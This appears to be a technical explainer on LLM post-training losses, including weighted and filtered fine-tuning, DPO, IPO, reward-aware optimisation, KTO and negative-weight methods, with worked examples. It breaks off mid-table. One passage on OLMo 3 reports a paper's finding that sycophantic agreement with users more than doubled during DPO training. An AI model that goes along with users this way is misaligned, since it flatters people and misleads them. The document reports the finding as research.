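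Using advantages, which means subtracting each problem's average score from its responses' scores, almost eliminates the difference. The total weights become 11 for the easy problem and 13 for the hard one. Wang and colleagues explain that this subtraction approximates dividing by Z(x), the constant that the simplified weighted loss leaves out. It doesn't help a binary filter, because a correct response to either problem scores above that problem's average. The filter still keeps nine examples of the easy problem and one of the hard one.

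Filtered fine-tuning needs a different correction, because easy problems can dominate training. Singh and colleagues prevented this by capping the number of solutions they kept for each problem. Keeping only the best response to each prompt has the same effect, as does dividing each example's weight by the number of responses kept for its prompt.

Some methods also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the prompt's scores. *Ada-RS* (2026), a method for teaching models when to reason at length, does this, then randomly accepts or rejects each response with a probability based on the standardised score. On average, this has the same effect as using the acceptance probability as a weight. Standardising within a prompt can magnify trivial differences. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 produce the same standardised values as scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. For reinforcement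 learning on tasks with very different scoring rules, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* subtracted each prompt's own average but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

### Setting the threshold

An absolute threshold applies one standard to every prompt, so a hard prompt may contribute no responses. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that none of n samples passes is 0.95ⁿ, which is 81% with four samples and 19% with 32. This is why hard problems were so scarce in Chaudhry's filtered data. A per-prompt rule such as best-of-n keeps a response for every prompt, even when all of them are wrong.

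Some unsolved prompts are not worth recovering. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team sorted software tasks by how often an internal model solved them. Flawed tasks, with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the stated task, were much more common among the tasks it never solved. Sampling more heavily on such tasks would waste compute, and a response that eventually passed might not be a good example. STaR's practice of revealing the answers to hard problems can also produce bad examples. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that it led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

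Developers can combine a fixed score cut-off with other checks. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, they set a separate threshold for each type of task, because a multiple-choice answer is scored as right or wrong, while a box drawn around an object gets partial credit for overlap. A language model then judged the reasoning, and the developers favoured questions on which the surviving responses agreed. About a million examples remained.

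The threshold can also change during training. Singh and colleagues explain that ReST fine-tuned the model several times on each batch of samples and raised the threshold each time. In the four-answer example, a hundred samples would supply about 50 training examples at a threshold of 0.3, 20 at 0.6 and 5 at 0.9. The model learns first from a large set of mixed quality and last from a small set of its best responses. If the only scores are 0 and 1, raising the threshold has no effect, because every threshold between them selects the same responses.

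A quantile cut-off keeps a fixed share of the outputs rather than every output above a fixed score. This is convenient with a reward model, whose scores have no absolute meaning, and the threshold rises automatically as the policy improves. But it keeps the same share of a bad batch as of a good one. If the developer applies it to all prompts together, outputs from easy prompts can make up most of the data kept.

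Best-of-n only requires the best response to each prompt to score highest, while an absolute threshold requires scores to mean the same thing across prompts. Even for best-of-n, the choice of scorer can depend on how accuracy is measured. The Qwen Team tested several sets of instructions for a model that judged up to four versions of a software project, using the project's own tests as the standard. One set picked the best version most often, 67% of the time. Another picked it 62% of the time but had a smaller average loss in test score, 0.081 instead of 0.089.

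### Filters compared with graded weights

In an early comparison, Wang and colleagues tested binary and exponential weights using only recorded data. Their binary filter kept an action if its predicted payoff was above the policy's average. On a simple balancing task, the filter scored 860 and exponential weights scored 664. They attribute the gap to the exponentially weighted policy copying too many mediocre actions. On a simulated humanoid running task, exponential weights scored 586, while the filter kept only 10–12% of the actions and scored 412. A stricter filter that kept 2–5% scored 226. A filter can thus be too strict when the task is complex and the policy needs many examples to learn it.

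A filter can also be too lenient. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027) trained a model to reason about a customer's past purchases and then predict the next one. GPT-5.4 wrote five alternative chains of reasoning for each example, and the researchers scored each chain by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct product. They compared three ways to choose one of the five, then gave every resulting model the same reinforcement learning. They evaluated the models with NDCG@10, which is 1 if the correct product comes first and 0 if it falls outside the top ten.

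| Which reasoning to keep | NDCG@10 | Correct product ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 0.0587 | 2.41% |
| The first with a positive score | 0.0594 | 2.48% |
| The highest-scoring, if positive | 0.0746 | 4.43% |

The pass/fail filter was hardly better than chance because 94% of the candidates passed. Choosing the best of the same five candidates raised NDCG@10 by 26% over the filter. Nearly all the useful information in the scores was in the differences between passing candidates, which a filter ignores.

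*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (Chen, Hansen-Estruch et al., 2026) compared filtering with exponential weights on 357,300 outputs from a model that writes out its reasoning and then draws an image. A vision model scored how well each image matched its prompt. The filter kept the 57% of outputs that scored at least 0.5. The exponential weights used scores standardised over the whole dataset, with a β equivalent to 0.2 standard deviations. The average weight was 73.9 and the largest was 262, which implies an effective sample size of at least 100,000.

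Exponential weighting did better than filtering on every measure. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, it scored 0.83, while the filtered model scored 0.78, the same as the starting model. On a test of rendering text within images, exponential weighting scored 0.189 and the filtered model scored 0.009. The filter may have failed because a cut-off of 0.5 missed more than half of the incorrect images in a separate set labelled by an object detector.

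However, part of the difference may come from how the losses were normalised. Chen and colleagues divided the text loss by the sum of the weights but not the image loss, so exponential weighting also made the image loss count for more overall. A variant that weighted only the text loss avoided this problem and scored 0.79 on GenEval and 0.057 on text rendering. But it trained on good and bad images equally, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting rule either.

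Graded weights do not always work better than a cut-off. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested both during pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models of 124 million parameters to avoid toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. Filtering at a quantile of document scores ranked first or second at reducing unwanted content, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Weights exponential in score or in advantage reduced unwanted content only slightly and still harmed general ability.

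The best method overall kept all the text and labelled it. It put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, and at generation time the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. The model could therefore learn from bad text without imitating it, and without any negative gradient. Part of the advantage over filtering may come from finer labelling. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) acknowledges, the filter removed whole documents, so it discarded good sentences too.

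### Discarding parts of a coding session

The Qwen Team tested finer-grained weighting on sessions between people and a coding agent. They divided each session into spans, each containing the agent's work on one request, and used the person's feedback to label every span positive, neutral or negative. They multiplied the SFT loss on each token by a weight of 1.2 in positive spans and 1.0 in neutral ones, and varied the weight in negative spans. The table shows the average share of tasks solved on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

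| Weight on negative spans | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1.0 (plain SFT) | 41.8% |

Discarding the negative spans gave a result 4.6 points lower than plain SFT. Discarding whole sessions that ended in failure or that the user abandoned did not bring a significant gain either. The Qwen Team concludes that negative spans still contain useful material. This is plausible, since an attempt that ends in an error may include many sensible steps. The best setting was very mild, with a weight of 1.2 for positive spans and 0.8 for negative ones. If a positive span scores 1 and a negative span scores 0, this ratio corresponds to exponential weighting with β at about 2.5.

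The results do not form a smooth curve, so the exact best weight is uncertain. Halving the weight did more harm than discarding the spans, though it should have done less if lost data were the only problem. Variation between training runs may explain some of this. The finding that mild weighting beat heavy weighting is better supported than the 2.6-point gain at a weight of 0.8, because it rests on two poor results, at 0 and 0.5.

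The team then tried Span-KTO, which adapts a preference method called KTO to individual spans. It raises the probability of positive spans relative to the reference model, lowers that of negative spans and applies plain SFT to neutral ones. Span-KTO beat plain SFT and weighted SFT on all five coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, plain SFT solved 54.2% of tasks, weighted SFT about 55.2% and Span-KTO 59.8%. On an internal benchmark, Span-KTO solved 28.1% and plain SFT 14.8%. Weighted SFT came close to Span-KTO on OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of the software it runs in. It scored 67.0% there and Span-KTO 67.4%, both well above plain SFT's 62.3%.

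Span-KTO also improved the agent's behaviour on tasks it failed to solve. A language model rated these attempts 34.5% higher for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication than those of the plain SFT model. The Qwen Team attributes Span-KTO's lead over weighted SFT to the explicit push away from negative spans, which non-negative weights cannot provide. But Span-KTO also changes the loss on positive spans and compares both kinds of span with a reference model. Testing Span-KTO without its negative-span term would show how much of the gain comes from that push.

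## The case for training on pairs of better and worse outputs

In preference optimisation, each training example is a preference pair, made up of a prompt, a better response (*chosen*) and a worse one (*rejected*). Training makes the policy favour the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. The argument for this approach is that it aims at the same target distribution as weighted fine-tuning, needs only comparisons, and trains directly against bad outputs.

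### Deriving the DPO loss

The target distribution is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), a formula that turns scores into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards, from policy to scores. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term measures how much more likely the response is under the target than under the reference model. The second depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real prompt, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels:

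P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

= σ( β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) )

The scores have dropped out, leaving only probabilities that a language model can supply. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of π*, and adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss is

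**L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)) ) ]**

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref), the response's *implicit score*, in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any set of scores, some policy has implicit scores that match them up to a constant for each prompt, so the substitution loses no generality.

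In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, the target raises the probability of answer D from 0.05 to 0.172 and lowers that of answer A from 0.50 to 0.233. Their implicit scores are 0.5 × log(0.172/0.05) = 0.62 and 0.5 × log(0.233/0.50) = −0.38. The gap between them is 1.0, the same as the gap between their true scores of 1 and 0. Both implicit scores are below the true ones by β log Z, which is 0.38 here.

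### The gradient and its automatic weight

Let m be the chosen response's implicit score minus the rejected one's. It starts at zero, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The derivative of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and the reference model is frozen, so its terms vanish from the gradient:

**∇L_DPO = −β · E[ σ(−m) · (∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)) ]**

Each training step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with a strength proportional to σ(−m). That factor is 0.88 for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly with m = −2, and 0.5 for every pair at the start. It falls to 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4, so pairs already ranked correctly soon stop contributing much. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate. As with the single negative weight discussed earlier, the unweighted loss has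 no lower limit, so nothing slows the push on a response that is already very unlikely.

The weight has a drawback when labels are wrong. If a rater marked the worse response as chosen, a policy that ranks the two correctly has a negative m, so the pair gets a large weight. A correct ranking here means that the better response is more likely relative to the worse one than it is under the reference model. At the target in the example, m is 1 for D over A, but A is still more likely.

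### Why use pairs

Comparing two responses is easier for a rater than giving each an absolute score, because consistent scoring requires applying one scale to every prompt. Absolute ratings can still be the better data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that predicts ratings of five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. The company found that such models captured small differences between similar responses better than models fitted to pairwise rankings.

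Pairs also remove differences in average score between prompts. When NVIDIA scored one model's responses, the average helpfulness was higher on synthetic prompts than on real users' requests, which were harder. A single cut-off would favour the synthetic prompts, but both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the difference cancels. This can discard useful information, because the DPO loss does not include a prompt's average score, which *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses to measure how difficult the prompt is for the model.

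The two families differ most clearly in how they treat bad outputs. DPO directly lowers the probability of a particular bad response, and pairing it with a better one helps to isolate what was wrong. Suppose two solutions share their first ten lines and then one makes an algebra mistake. When a model is trained to imitate the correct solution, much of the update goes to the shared lines. In the DPO gradient, the terms for those lines appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel exactly, and the update comes entirely from the text after the solutions diverge.

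Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment gives some support to this argument. They started from a model that already summarised Reddit posts and trained it on human comparisons of summaries. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not improve the model significantly. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. But this was a weak test of imitation, because each chosen summary was only the better of two, while RAFT kept the best of up to 32.

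### Turning scores into pairs

Scored outputs do not come in pairs, so developers need a rule for matching them. They commonly sample several responses to a prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt and having a language model score most of them from 1 to 10. The developers kept pairs with large differences in score. When several responses tied for the lowest score, the developers used up to two of them as rejected responses. NVIDIA paired a correct response with an incorrect one where it had a verifier, and otherwise relied mainly on its reward model in later rounds.

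Choosing the rejected response at random may work about as well as choosing the worst one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites experiments in which the two methods gave similar results when the chosen response was the best available. It concludes that the quality of the chosen response usually matters more than that of the rejected one. If so, much of DPO's benefit comes from good examples, as it does in filtered fine-tuning.

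Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) showed in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the choice of rejected response still has some effect. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt and selected seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, the best pairing in most cases was the response two standard deviations above the mean with the one two below. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18%, about three percentage points more than the usual pairing of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With a rejected response only one standard deviation below the chosen one, the win rate was 34.63%.

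These results support a minimum gap but not the largest possible one. Best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss of the six pairings compared, which Xiao and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. The automatic weight is another possible explanation, because m grows quickly when a pair is very easy to tell apart, and the pair soon adds little to training. For large samples, they recommend taking the best of all the responses as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. They describe the worst of five as an approximation of two standard deviations below the mean, but it is a rough one, since the lowest of five normally distributed scores averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below.

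Developers can also create new pairs as the model changes, as in iterative DPO. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes three rounds of this, with a reward model scoring the current policy's new answers after each round. Using new pairs brings DPO closer to on-policy training.

When people supply the labels, comparisons are the main expense. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many responses and asking raters to compare only the most informative pairs. The method estimates how much each comparison would reduce the uncertainty that matters for the final policy. In tests on film reviews and assistant dialogues, it needed fewer labels than common selection rules to reach the same quality.

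### Prompts with tied scores

A prompt yields no pair if all its responses score the same. *BEACON* (2025) describes sampling 16 responses per prompt and leaving such prompts out of that round of DPO. Ties are rare with a reward model's fine-grained scores but common with a verifier's. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, four attempts will all be correct in 66% of cases.

Training on pairs of tied responses would not help. If a developer included a tied pair twice, once in each order, the combined loss would be lowest at m = 0, where training starts, so the pair would only keep the ratio of the two responses' probabilities at its original value. The target distribution also preserves this ratio when the scores are equal. Filtered fine-tuning can still use tied correct solutions, which may help if the model would otherwise forget how to solve the problem.

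### Losing the size of the gap

A pair records which response was better but not by how much, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons can hide the intensity of a preference. With many human labels, how often raters disagree partly shows that intensity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters pick the better response 73% of the time when the score gap is 1.0 but only 52% of the time when it is 0.1. If enough raters compare the same two responses, or similar ones, DPO can recover the gap from how often they prefer each one.

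This no longer works when a program forms the pairs from scores. The higher-scored response is then always preferred, and score gaps of 0.1 and 1.0 produce identical data. The loss for either pair keeps falling as m grows, so training pushes m up without limit for both. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the KL penalty does not prevent this. If one of two responses is always preferred, the DPO optimum gives it a probability of 1 for every value of β. A response that raters prefer 80% of the time can also look as if it is always preferred if the dataset contains a single comparison of the two.

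*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* argues that a separate reward model gives some protection against overfitting, because in practice it never fits the infinite score gap that unanimous labels imply. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. Stopping training early can limit the overfitting, but the result then depends on when training stops as well as on β.

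Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target. It replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

L_IPO = E[ ( log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)) − 1/(2β) )² ]

In terms of implicit scores, the loss is lowest at m = 1/2 and rises beyond that point. If two responses start at 50% each and one always wins, IPO raises the winner's probability to 62% at β = 1 and to 99% at β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference on toy problems with three or four options, where DPO moved to extreme probabilities at every β and IPO stayed closer to the reference when β was large. IPO restores control over drift but doesn't account for how much better one response is than the other. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that every pair gets the same target, which is too high for close pairs and too low for clear ones.

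NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimisation, developed for Nemotron-4, puts the scores back into the loss. The company had noticed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and that DPO made the model unlearn these good responses unnecessarily. If g is the gap between the two scores, the new loss is

L_RPO = E[ σ(g)·log(σ(g)/σ(m)) + (1 − σ(g))·log((1 − σ(g))/(1 − σ(m))) ]

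This loss is the KL divergence between the reward model's and the policy's predictions of how often the chosen response would win. The report also includes a factor that rescales g, and NVIDIA set it to 1. The loss pushes m up with strength σ(g) − σ(m), which is zero when m = g and reverses when m exceeds g. At the start of training, when m = 0, the strength is 0.23 for a gap of 1.0 and 0.02 for a gap of 0.1, while DPO's is 0.5 for both. As g goes to infinity, this loss becomes DPO's.

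The table shows how much each loss would multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, for a single pair at β = 0.5.

| Loss | Score gap of 0.1 | Score gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, higher score always wins | no limit | no limit |
| IPO, higher score always wins | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Reward-aware | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Target distribution | 1.2 | 7.4 |

The reward-aware loss matches the target distribution, but it is less simple than training on comparisons alone, because it needs scores whose differences are meaningful and errors in the size of those differences affect training.

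NVIDIA's results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of the loss. After SFT, the model met all the requirements of 61.4% of prompts on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following. DPO raised this to 61.7%, and the first round of reward-aware training raised it to 78.2%. On GSM8K, the scores after the same three stages were 87.9%, 88.5% and 91.1%. However, the reward-aware round started from the DPO model and used 300,000 pairs instead of 160,000, with looser filtering of the chosen responses. Both the DPO and reward-aware stages also included an SFT loss on the chosen responses, partly because NVIDIA had seen the probability of those responses fall under DPO alone.

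### Length and the reference model

DPO sums token log-probabilities over a whole response, so long responses can produce larger changes than short ones. A change of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over 100 tokens and 5 over 500. Length normalisation divides each sum by the number of tokens. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses length normalisation, removes the reference model and requires the chosen response to lead the rejected one by a margin γ.

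L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_c|)·log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|)·log π(y_r|x) − γ ) ]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. SimPO aims to train on the quantity that matters during generation, when no reference model is present. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO also saves memory, and it beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. But its loss no longer follows from the target distribution and has no explicit penalty for drift, so Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy near its starting point.

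Developers can normalise for length and still keep the reference model. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports doing this for a small model that had first learned from a larger one. The DPO stage used 140 updates of 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 pairs, with β = 5. This β is not comparable to the 0.1 in *TPMM-DPO*, because dividing by length turns a β of 5 into 0.01 per unit of total log-probability for a 500-token response.

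### Current use

Lambert concludes from several comparisons that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and lets them test new data quickly. DPO now often serves as a middle stage of training. OLMo 3's developers, for example, placed it between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage used 125,000 pairs from a heuristic called delta learning, which contrasts a stronger model's responses with a weaker one's. Another 125,000 came from a GPT-based judge, and 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

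The same paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what a user says, more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the judged pairs raised the rate less than training only on the delta-learning pairs. The argument that pairs isolate differences also applies to unintended differences, because DPO can reinforce any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses.

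In speech generation, DPO's results can depend heavily on β. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, used human recordings as the chosen responses and a speech model's own output as the rejected ones. The untrained model had a word error rate of 3.87%. DPO raised it to 4.59% at β = 0.1 and to 29.78% at β = 0.01. At the lower β, the policy has to move ten times as far for the automatic weight to shrink by the same amount. The recordings were also imperfect targets, because converting them into the model's own speech tokens removed most of their advantage in clarity. Even so, two other losses did better on the same data, with error rates between 3.67% and 3.77% at both settings. Both score the chosen and rejected responses separately instead of training only on the gap between them.

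## The case for penalising bad outputs without pairing them

A loss that scores good and bad responses separately does not need them to answer the same prompt. Developers can therefore keep every scored output and give the bad ones negative weights in a weighted fine-tuning loss. This uses data that filtered fine-tuning and DPO discard. If a model fails a problem in all eight attempts, neither method can use the results, but a loss with negative weights can still train the model to avoid those failures. It can also use a single reply that a user marked as unhelpful.

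Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025), in *wd1*, point out a weakness of purely positive weights. Such weights push up every response in the sample, including bad ones, at the expense of responses that the model did not happen to write. If four responses all score zero, exponential weights reinforce all four equally. Their remedy subtracts a second set of weights that favours the worst responses. With a for a response's advantage and ψ for the sharpness of the weighting, the net weight is

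exp(ψa)/Σexp(ψa) − exp(−ψa)/Σexp(−ψa)

In the four-answer example, with one sample of each answer and ψ = 1, the net weights of A to D are about −0.26, −0.06, 0.08 and 0.23. When all the scores are equal, every net weight is zero and the model does not change. Tang and colleagues applied this method to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The trained model solved 76.4% of Sudoku puzzles, 58.8 percentage points more than when trained with a version of GRPO. The method also avoids some probability ratios that are hard to estimate for such models, so negative weights may not explain the whole gain.

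### Why a plain negative weight fails

The obvious loss for a scored response is −r·log π(y|x), with r positive for good responses and negative for bad ones. When r is negative, this loss has no lower bound. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, prove this and give the derivative:

∂L/∂π = −r/π

With r = −1, the derivative of the loss is 2 when the response has a probability of 0.5, 100 at 0.01 and 10,000 at 0.0001, so the loss gets steeper as the model gets better at avoiding the response.

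A network produces a raw number for each option, called a *logit*, and the software exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities that sum to one. The derivative with respect to the bad response's own logit has size |r|·(1 − π), where r is the response's score and π is its probability. With |r| = 1, this is 0.5, 0.99 and 0.9999 when π is 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001. The derivative stays bounded, but it does not shrink as the response becomes rarer. Training therefore keeps lowering the logit of a response that the model has already stopped giving, and because responses share parameters, this changes other text as well.

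The problem largely disappears with on-policy data. As *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains, a policy that draws fresh samples seldom produces a response it has learned to avoid, so that response soon stops contributing to training. In a stored dataset, the bad response remains as frequent as before. The paper tested this on Llama 3 8B, with 16 stored solutions to each GSM8K training problem, scores of +1 and −1, and no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, then degraded it so badly that by the end most of its outputs lacked a final answer in the required form.

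### Four repairs

The repairs all make the push on a bad response fade as the response becomes unlikely. The simplest is Liu and colleagues' reward-informed fine-tuning (RIFT), which keeps the logarithm for good responses and replaces it with the probability itself for bad ones:

L_RIFT = −E_good[ r · log π(y|x) ] − E_bad[ r · π(y|x) ]

The replacement comes from the approximation log π ≈ π − 1, which is accurate only near π = 1. Liu and colleagues accept the inaccuracy because the replacement keeps the penalty between 0 and |r| and gives it a constant slope in π. Its gradient with respect to the response's log-probability is |r|·π. This would be far too weak for a whole response, since the probability of any long response is close to zero before training. They explain the penalty in terms of individual tokens, whose probabilities are large enough for it to have an effect.

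Tapered off-policy Reinforce (TOPR) compares the response's current probability with its probability μ under the policy that generated it. Its update direction is

E_good[ r · ∇log π(y|x) ] + E_bad[ min(π(y|x)/μ(y|x), 1) · r · ∇log π(y|x) ]

A stored bad response starts with its full negative weight, however long it is, and loses weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Capping the ratio π/μ at 1 prevents very large weights. Good responses keep their full weight. Ordinary importance sampling, the standard correction for off-policy data, would multiply the weights of good responses by π/μ too, so if the policy had become unlikely to give a good response, that response's probability would recover slowly. On a dataset with 60% wrong answers and loosened limits on gradient size, ordinary importance sampling raised the share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved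 the model.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their loss from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let s be log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The loss for a single labelled response is

good: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(s − z₀)))

bad: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − s)))

The λs weight each kind of response, and z₀ estimates how far the policy has drifted overall. To limit computation, the method matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative result with zero. If training makes all text of a certain kind more likely, z₀ rises along with s and the loss on good responses hardly improves, so the policy has to learn something more specific.

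The S-shaped curve is flat at both ends, so KTO's gradient fades both for responses the policy already handles well and for those it gets badly wrong. DPO's automatic weight instead increases for pairs the policy ranks badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that ignoring very hard examples protects KTO from wrong labels, but note that it can also make the model miss correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn.

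One ablation in the KTO paper tests the plain loss directly. Replacing KTO's S-curve with a straight line makes the gradient the same as that of −r·log π with scores of +1 and −1. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, this version scored 6.1%, compared with 52.6% for normal KTO and 46.3% before training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 42.0%, slightly higher than before training, so a developer who checked only school mathematics would have missed the damage.

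Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), described by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, is the least obvious of the repairs. Suppose the old policy answers a prompt correctly with probability q. Its responses are then a mixture of right and wrong ones:

π_old = q · π_right + (1 − q) · π_wrong

Rearranging gives π_wrong = (π_old − q·π_right)/(1 − q). The model in training stands in for π_right, and the formula turns it into an implied distribution over wrong answers. Training fits the model to the right answers and the implied distribution to the wrong ones, both by maximum likelihood. With R for π/π_old, the loss is

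right: −log R

wrong: −log( (1 − q·R)/(1 − q) )

In the four-answer example with a cut-off of 0.6, C and D are right and q is 0.2. The loss on A starts at zero and falls to −log(1/0.8), or −0.22, if A's probability reaches zero, so suppressing A can lower the loss by at most 0.22. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training on the wrong answers alone would lead to the same policy as training on the right ones, which here gives C a probability of 0.75 and D 0.25. Under NFT, wrong answers therefore leave the target policy unchanged but provide more information about it when the sample is limited.

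The table shows how quickly each push on answer A fades, relative to its strength when A had its original probability of 0.50.

| Loss | A at 0.25 | A at 0.05 | A at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain negative weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RIFT | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| TOPR | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| KTO, β = 1 and z₀ = 0 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| NFT, q = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At KTO's usual β of 0.1, the push would still be at 95% of its original strength in the last column. It can fall much further on long responses, because small changes per token add up. If each of 1,000 tokens loses 0.05 in log-probability, s falls by 50 and the push drops to about 3%.

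### Where one step sends the probability

None of these losses specifies what the model should do instead of the bad response. To see what happens by default, suppose the model has one logit for each of the four answers and takes a step of size 1 along the gradient of log π. Pushing A down lowers its logit by 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 and raises every other logit by that answer's probability: 0.30 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D. Pushing D up raises its logit by 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and lowers the others by their probabilities.

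| Answer | Score | Start | After pushing A down | After pushing D up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.324 | 0.387 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.433 | 0.284 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.165 |
| Expected score | | 0.275 | 0.360 | 0.394 |

When A is pushed down, three quarters of its lost probability goes to B, because B was already the most likely alternative. D, the best answer, gains almost nothing. Pushing D up instead more than triples its probability and gives a higher expected score. However, comparing single steps is biased towards the positive update, because A appears ten times as often as D in samples from this model.

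Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, make the same argument for individual tokens. If a wrong answer contains a token y with probability π_y, the update changes the logits in proportion to

−π_y · (1 − π_y) for the token itself, and +π_v · π_y for every other token v

This is the direction of the step in the table, multiplied by π_y. Reinforcing a token reverses both signs, so it lowers every alternative, including other tokens that would also have led to a right answer. Penalising a token raises the alternatives, most of all those the model already gives high probability. Wrong answers also contain many tokens of ordinary grammar, but the model gives those tokens probabilities near 1, so the factor 1 − π_y keeps their penalties small. Once the model stops making a mistake, the updates against it stop.

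The argument depends on a strong base model. Suppose a model ranks four answers, A to D, from most to least likely. If B is correct, penalising A once makes B much more likely. If only D is correct, training has to penalise A, then B, then C before D becomes likely. Zhu and colleagues accordingly describe training on wrong answers as refining what a model already knows rather than teaching it new behaviour.

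### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. For each batch, they sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, and a verifier scored right answers +1 and wrong answers −1. One run updated the model only on right answers and another only on wrong ones, while PPO and GRPO used both.

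The table gives pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and a high pass@256 means that the model solves a large share of problems at least once in 256 attempts. The last row is a version of Reinforce that trains on both right and wrong answers but multiplies the weight of right ones by 0.1.

| Trained on | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
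|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
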